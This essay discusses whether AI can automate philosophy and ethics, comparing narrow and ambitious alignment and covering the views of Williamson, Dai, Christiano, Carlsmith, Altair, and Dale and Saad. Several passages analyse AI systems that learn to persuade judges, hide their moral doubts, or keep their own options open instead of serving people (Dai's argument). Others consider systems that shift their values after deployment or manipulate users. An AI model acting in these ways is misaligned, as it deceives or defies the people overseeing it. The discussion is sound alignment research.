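Williamson's advice to philosophers would make their work easier to check. According to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk about his method, he prefers precision to profundity and wants philosophers to build formal models with testable predictions where they can. Van Roojen's counterexample to Blackburn shows what such precision can achieve.

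In reply to the 2026 post, Dai asked why we understand other subjects so much better. Logic and set theory give an imperfect but useful formal account of mathematics. Solomonoff induction does something similar for science. It predicts what comes next using every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry this out in full, but it describes an ideal exactly. Philosophers have no comparable account of their own subject. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly argues that the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of a proper definition of success.

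Some people explain the difference by how we use the word "philosophy". If questions leave philosophy once people know how to settle them, philosophy would lag almost by definition, but an AI system could move a question out of philosophy by finding a new method for settling it. Others complained that the summary of Williamson's claims proves too little, because "religion" could replace "philosophy" in nearly every line. That is a little unfair, since the summary lists his conclusions and not his arguments.

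The post's author thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, and for the near future that seems correct. Even if Williamson is right about methods, the lag could still occur, because verifiable rewards depend on an automatic check that is easy to run, not on whether two subjects use similar reasoning. His view is more promising for the parts of philosophy that already have proofs. A system trained on Lean should be good at finding theorems like Arrhenius's, though not necessarily at choosing between the principles those theorems show to be in conflict.

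### Is judging an argument easier than producing one?

Philosophers might not need an automatic check if they could recognise good work that they could not have produced. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, since it is easier to see that Parfit is doing excellent philosophy than to write as well as he did. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions, and that developers train the systems to do better. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

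Critics respond by comparing philosophy to chess, where checking that a suggested move is the best one takes about as much work as finding it. To be certain, we would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. For chess on ever larger boards, the time needed for either task grows exponentially in the worst case. A philosophical argument might be similar, because it is sound only if every objection has an answer that survives further objections, and nobody knows how far this continues.

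One response is that a conclusion would not be very useful knowledge if we could support it only by trying every alternative, because we could not generalise from it. People can usually check what they have learned with less effort than it took to learn it. This is true of most mathematics, but less clearly true of ethics. If somebody claimed to have a good theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, its principles would need testing against cases nobody has thought of yet.

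The chess comparison supports the optimists less than it first appears to. Computers play chess far better than people, although nobody can prove that most of their moves are best. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its only feedback was whether it won, drew or lost. It didn't need to verify each move because every game ended with a result that both players had to accept. Philosophical arguments don't end with such a result, so systems that argued with each other would have to be scored by a judge, and might learn to persuade the judge.

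The grading plan has the same weakness at every stage. If the first human graders prefer a certain style of argument, the systems they select may prefer it even more. Forethought's podcast has raised a related worry that graders could reject moral conclusions merely because they seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting the conclusions they agree on. That would be better than trusting one system, but systems that learned from the same books could share blind spots, as the Italian geometers did.

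Carl Shulman's proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog considers the most promising, relies less on graders. Developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions about particular cases or to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask the best one about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best for other questions, and that a good reasoner with bad moral intuitions might stay wrong. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

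Nobody seems to have tried Shulman's proposal, but researchers could test part of it now. They could choose the way of reasoning that works best in mathematics and see whether it also produces the best forecasts. If it didn't, there would be little reason to expect it to work in ethics. Success would be only modestly encouraging, because forecasters eventually find out what happened, and ethics may have no comparable check.

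## What follows for research on AI values?

Any plan for getting AI systems to find the right answers in ethics, including Shulman's, competes with narrow alignment for money and researchers. A common argument for putting narrow alignment first runs as follows:

1. Fields without empirical feedback rarely make progress.
2. Ambitious alignment depends on such fields, mainly ethics and metaethics.
3. So researchers should put their effort into narrow alignment.

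History gives line 1 some support. Before chemists and doctors had reliable experiments, they mostly belonged to rival schools that argued for generations and settled little. One reason may be that errors accumulate in long arguments. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 20 steps has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout, and a chain of 50 steps about 8%. An experiment along the way can reveal a mistake before people build on it.

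Mathematicians hardly ever experiment, but they can write proofs with hundreds of steps because they have another way to catch mistakes. If 5% of steps are wrong at first and somebody finds and repairs 99 of every 100 wrong steps, 0.05% of steps stay wrong, and a chain of 50 has about a 98% chance of being right. The calculation is the same whether somebody finds the mistakes with a microscope or a proof assistant, so line 1 is false as worded.

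Fields rarely make progress without a strong check of some kind. The Italian geometers are good evidence for this, since their results became unreliable as they came to rely on intuition instead of proof. The continuum hypothesis is further evidence. Set theorists are excellent at proving things, but they still disagree about this hypothesis, which no proof from the standard axioms can settle.

We can judge a check without knowing whether its field has made progress, for example by asking whether opponents accept its results and whether it shows which assumption failed. We need such standards because the repaired premise would be empty if we called a check strong only when its field had made progress. By these standards, the checks in ethics are much weaker than proof.

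The rejection of slavery might show that people can make moral progress with weak checks. Almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, and most of us regard this as an advance in knowledge, although nobody proved it. But this advance took many centuries, and AI developers may not have that long.

Even with the repaired premise, the conclusion needs two more assumptions. One is that slow progress makes ethics a poor use of effort, which depends on how much is at stake and how many people already work on it. The other is that narrow alignment can succeed without much help from ethics.

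### Christiano's case for the narrow approach

Christiano had his own reasons for thinking the ambitious approach would be hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about what they want, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he doubted that in many of these cases "what I want" refers to any single thing. An ambitious system would also have to extend people's preferences to population ethics and to technologies nobody has foreseen. He didn't think it was clear how to do this, even with unlimited computing power.

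A narrow system only has to do at least as well as a person would, and to make improvements that people would reliably recognise as improvements. This makes its work easy to check. For example, a user can see whether her appointment is on Tuesday. But the requirement also seems to limit what the system can do. A clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than we can, and people will want to use those plans even if they can't see why they are better. Christiano gave three reasons to think narrow methods might still achieve a lot.

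- **Instrumental goals.** People want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources and understand the world better, whatever else they turn out to want. A system could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity and leave the choice of final aims to its users.
- **Process.** A system that can't tell what a person would value in the distant future may still help her think about it, by correcting errors in her deliberation. We could then count an outcome as valuable if she would judge it so after thinking for long enough.
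- **Bootstrapping.** People with good assistants can make and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with their short-term goals may be all they need.

The proposal about process amounts to seeking wide reflective equilibrium with an assistant, so it is open to the same objection, that two careful people may reach different conclusions. The proposal about instrumental goals seems the strongest, because it requires no answers from ethics now and lets people use them later. It does require the system to learn a robust concept of "meaningful control". Christiano hoped the system could do this without deciding cases where people's intuitions conflict, since it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed.

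*What is narrow value learning?* uses "narrow" differently, to mean producing the behaviour we want in some limited domain, without expecting the system to cope with new situations. A program that learns to imitate a person at one task is narrow in this sense, but a system that uses all its ingenuity to gather resources is not, because it would soon leave any limited domain.

### Three kinds of research

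Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote a 2025 essay on how much alignment research AI systems could safely take over. In it, he sorted research by how people evaluate it.

- **Number-go-up** research has a precise measure of success, such as how well a language model predicts internet text.
- **Normal science** requires more judgement. People ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is correct.
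- **Conceptual research** is work that neither experiments nor formal methods can readily evaluate, so people have to think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because the methods for evaluating it are strong and well established, even when people apply them without a computer. He puts philosophy under conceptual research because philosophers disagree so widely and persistently. They agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true, but he thinks they still disagree enough about quality to justify some pessimism.

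His categories depend on how people evaluate an idea, not on how someone came up with it. Einstein made a large conceptual leap to arrive at relativity, but it was not conceptual research in this sense, because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Mathematics arguably belongs in all three categories. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, which is as precise as any measure. Judging whether a new definition is worth having takes the kind of taste that scientists need. Set theorists have to think and argue like philosophers about the continuum hypothesis. Ethics also falls into more than one category. Anyone can check Arrhenius's theorems as mathematics, but choosing which of his principles to give up is conceptual. The categories fit individual claims better than whole fields.

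A commenter under the essay called the categories a distraction and said that only the ease of verifying progress matters. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but replied that we also need to know what makes verification easy, and that experiments and formal methods are among the most important factors. He seems right, because a research manager who knows only that a question's answers are hard to verify doesn't know how to make verification easier.

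Another commenter made the more troubling point that we can usually judge whether an AI system is right when it names an important idea a paper has missed, but have nothing to examine when it answers that nothing is missing. Goldbach's conjecture has the same asymmetry, since one counterexample would refute it but no list of confirming cases can prove it. This is a problem for philosophy, where we often want to know that no serious objection is left.

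Scientists also depend on this kind of judgement. The commenter who raised this point had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. He thought the people who reported the lower figure had actually measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. If so, repeating their experiment would produce the same misleading number, and somebody would have to ask what it measured. But as Carlsmith replied, once somebody suggests this explanation, others can test it with new experiments. Moral philosophers can't test a suggestion about why an intuition misleads us in this way unless they already know the right answer.

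### Building better checks for philosophy

Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to require a good deal of conceptual research. His plan is to automate the empirical part of alignment research first, then use the automated researchers to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. Carlsmith suggests experiments such as these:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. Then see whether physicists who don't know the subject can use the system to reproduce those results.
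- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps them do better.
- Train a system on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Its results are evidence about how it would do at difficulty 3, where nobody can grade the answers.

The experiment with planted mistakes could show which kinds of assistance help people spot a bad argument. But the experimenters can only plant mistakes they already recognise. If philosophers share a false assumption, as the Italian geometers did, nobody will think of planting it.

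The method of increasing difficulty has a similar limit in ethics. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing a child for fun is wrong, so this could serve as an easy problem, but people already disagree about the footbridge case, which is fairly simple. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith acknowledges that ethics is worse off here than other conceptual subjects. Futurists can grade old forecasts, but moral philosophers can learn only that a consensus has formed, not that it is correct.

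### Agent foundations

A strong check helps little if researchers apply it to the wrong thing. This is the main worry about agent foundations, a field that tries to describe agents mathematically in the hope of making very capable ones safe. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) described his work as "not really math, not really science". He wants to understand something in the real world, but he spends his time stating and proving theorems, and he wrote that he had never felt the need for an experiment. His reasons were that powerful agents did not exist, that building one to study would be too dangerous, and that he thought existing AI models did not display what he was trying to understand. The last claim is harder to defend now that thousands of AI agents can work together on a proof for days.

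Altair compared agent foundations to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out much of what computers can and cannot do in a 1936 paper, and Altair doubts that he needed experiments. Altair thinks researchers now also have plenty of experience with agents, but mostly lack an understanding of what they already know.

In the longest reply to Altair's post, a critic objected that someone who never runs experiments cannot find out that his theory is about the wrong thing. Most elegant mathematics never describes anything outside mathematics, and we mainly hear about the exceptions. Computation may be one of the few everyday ideas with a neat formal definition. The critic added that researchers could already test theories of agency on humans and current AI models.

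A theorem of decision theory shows that if your preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, you choose as if you were maximising the average value of a single quantity, called utility. But an AI system might be a jumble of conflicting habits that meets none of the conditions. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that system, and we would have to study the system to find this out. Similarly, a proof in Lean can be correct even though its formal statement is not the one the author had in mind.

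Another commenter defended Altair's approach by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including several of Galileo's, Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded only because people later tested and corrected them. Both are partly right, because people can arrive at a good concept by reasoning alone but usually need to compare it with the world to learn that it was the right one. Altair can reasonably postpone experiments, but he will probably need them eventually.

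Researchers who want a formal theory of value face this problem in a worse form. Isabelle verified a theorem about the formal "ought" in Gewirth's argument, but critics can still deny that it is the "ought" they care about. An engineer could eventually compare a theory of agents with actual agents, whereas a theory of value can only be compared with people's moral judgements, which conflict.

### What each view in metaethics would recommend

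If there are moral facts that we can discover, ambitious alignment has a definite target. That would be a good reason to fund research into how to find them, and to put off irreversible decisions until someone has. It would be a weaker reason to build an ambitious system soon. Developers could instruct a system to follow whichever moral theory is true, but would still need to know whether it had found the right one.

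There may also be moral facts that we cannot discover. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider a sweeping version of the evolutionary debunking argument, according to which our values are deeply and irreparably mistaken. If this argument is sound, nobody can make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI system. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory does not help, because our judgement that it should comes from the same unreliable source.

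Strictly speaking, the argument also counts against narrow alignment, since "AI systems should do what their users intend" is a value judgement too. In practice, people who think moral facts cannot be known still want things, and a narrow system would help them get those things, while an ambitious system would pursue a goal that nobody could confirm it had achieved.

If many moralities are equally correct, developers cannot discover which one to use. They would have to decide whose values a system should follow and who gets a say, which are largely political questions. Philosophers could still help by working out what a chosen morality implies, much as set theorists work out what follows from an axiom without claiming that it is the only true one. An ambitious system could still make mistakes, such as misunderstanding the morality people chose for it.

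Since philosophers disagree about which of these views is right, developers need a policy that does tolerably well on all of them. Wei Dai thinks a competent person this unsure about morality should keep her options open by gathering resources that would be useful whatever turns out to matter, avoiding anything that might be a moral catastrophe, and waiting until moral philosophy is in better shape before using those resources. This closely resembles Christiano's proposal about instrumental goals. It seems sensible, but it is not neutral. If factory farming is already a catastrophe, for example, every year of waiting prolongs it. Other people may also feel threatened by someone who keeps accumulating resources for purposes she has not yet chosen.

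Dai concludes from this that an AI system that was good at philosophy would be unsure about morality too, so it would have the same reason to keep its own options open instead of serving us. If developers trained it to be certain that it should serve us, they might distort its reasoning about ethics in general or teach it to hide its doubts. They might reduce this conflict by having some systems do philosophical research and others follow instructions, but people would still have to judge the research before acting on it.

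### Dale and Saad's parliament

A debunking argument could affect an AI system even if the argument is unsound, because the system might believe it. Dale and Saad warn that a system could behave well throughout training, first encounter such an argument after deployment, and change its values. They doubt that developers could prevent this by deleting the relevant facts from the training data, because those facts appear in too many places and a capable system could look them up or work them out.

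Training a system to accept only the good debunking arguments is also risky. Dale and Saad consider an argument that our bias towards our own species grew out of tribal loyalty. A system that learned to accept this might also reject other beliefs with the same origin, including the belief that friends and family matter. They conclude that developers should prefer systems that change their values too little, as long as people can correct them. A system that ignores a sound argument can usually learn better later, but one that accepts a bad argument might do permanent harm before it does.

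Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misleads one member will probably fail to persuade the others. They suggest a small test with three copies of GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The testers would show the members invented evidence that we think early death is bad only through an accident of evolution, then ask them to vote on killing somebody in return for a slightly larger budget. The victim would not exist, but the members wouldn't know that. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

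This seems a useful safeguard, but three copies of the same model share most of their training, so they may accept the same bad arguments even if their opinions sound different. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that the proposal depends on inaction being the safer choice, which it often isn't in combat or on a motorway.

### Narrow alignment and manipulation

Narrow alignment needs some philosophy too. A system that does what its users intend must not manipulate them into intending something else, and what counts as manipulation is often unclear. Brainwashing obviously counts, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects very capable AI systems to predict and control people's reactions far better than advertisers or parents can.

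Suppose an assistant has to ask Ann for a decision. It can foresee that she will agree if it starts with the benefits and refuse if it starts with the risks, and it has to choose an order. Asking her which order she prefers doesn't solve the problem, because her answer may depend on how it words that question. Here a narrow system would have to go beyond what its users have told it, despite Christiano's hope that it could avoid such cases.

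Carlsmith sees this as an instance of extending a concept to cases it was not made for, which philosophers do all the time. AI researchers call the corresponding problem out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith wants AI systems to handle such cases with "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. A system needs both the ability and the disposition to reason in this way. He expects the ability to come with general intelligence, so he thinks the disposition is the bigger challenge.

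He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept. For example, people who share the same values might extend them differently when they ask whether pigs may be used in medical experiments. Teaching ethics to an AI system might therefore be less like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings may converge, and more like bringing it up in a culture. Its mistakes would then be harder to demonstrate than a mathematical error such as thinking 1,681 is prime, which a teacher can disprove to any pupil. A system that extends "manipulation" in a way we dislike may be perfectly consistent by its own standards.

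Carlsmith does not think developers must solve ethics before they build advanced AI. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that killing people, escaping human control and lying about one's motives are unacceptable. He therefore suggests that developers first build systems that avoid such behaviour, and then use them to help with the harder questions. But he worries that developers can't leave manipulation until later, because the systems that help with the harder questions will already be able to manipulate us.

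The argument for narrow alignment is therefore weaker than it looked, since narrow alignment also depends on a field without strong checks, but it depends on much less of that field. Developers need an account of manipulation that works for the systems they are about to build, and they can manage for now without a theory that ranks every possible population. That is a good reason to give most of the effort to narrow alignment and some of the rest to the philosophical questions it can't avoid.

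Researchers can also use experiments to answer part of the question about manipulation. They could have an assistant present the same choice to two groups, describing the benefits first to one and the risks first to the other, and compare how many people in each group agree. This would measure how much the order influences people, but not whether that influence is manipulative. A doctor who calmly explains the risks of smoking also changes people's minds, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.
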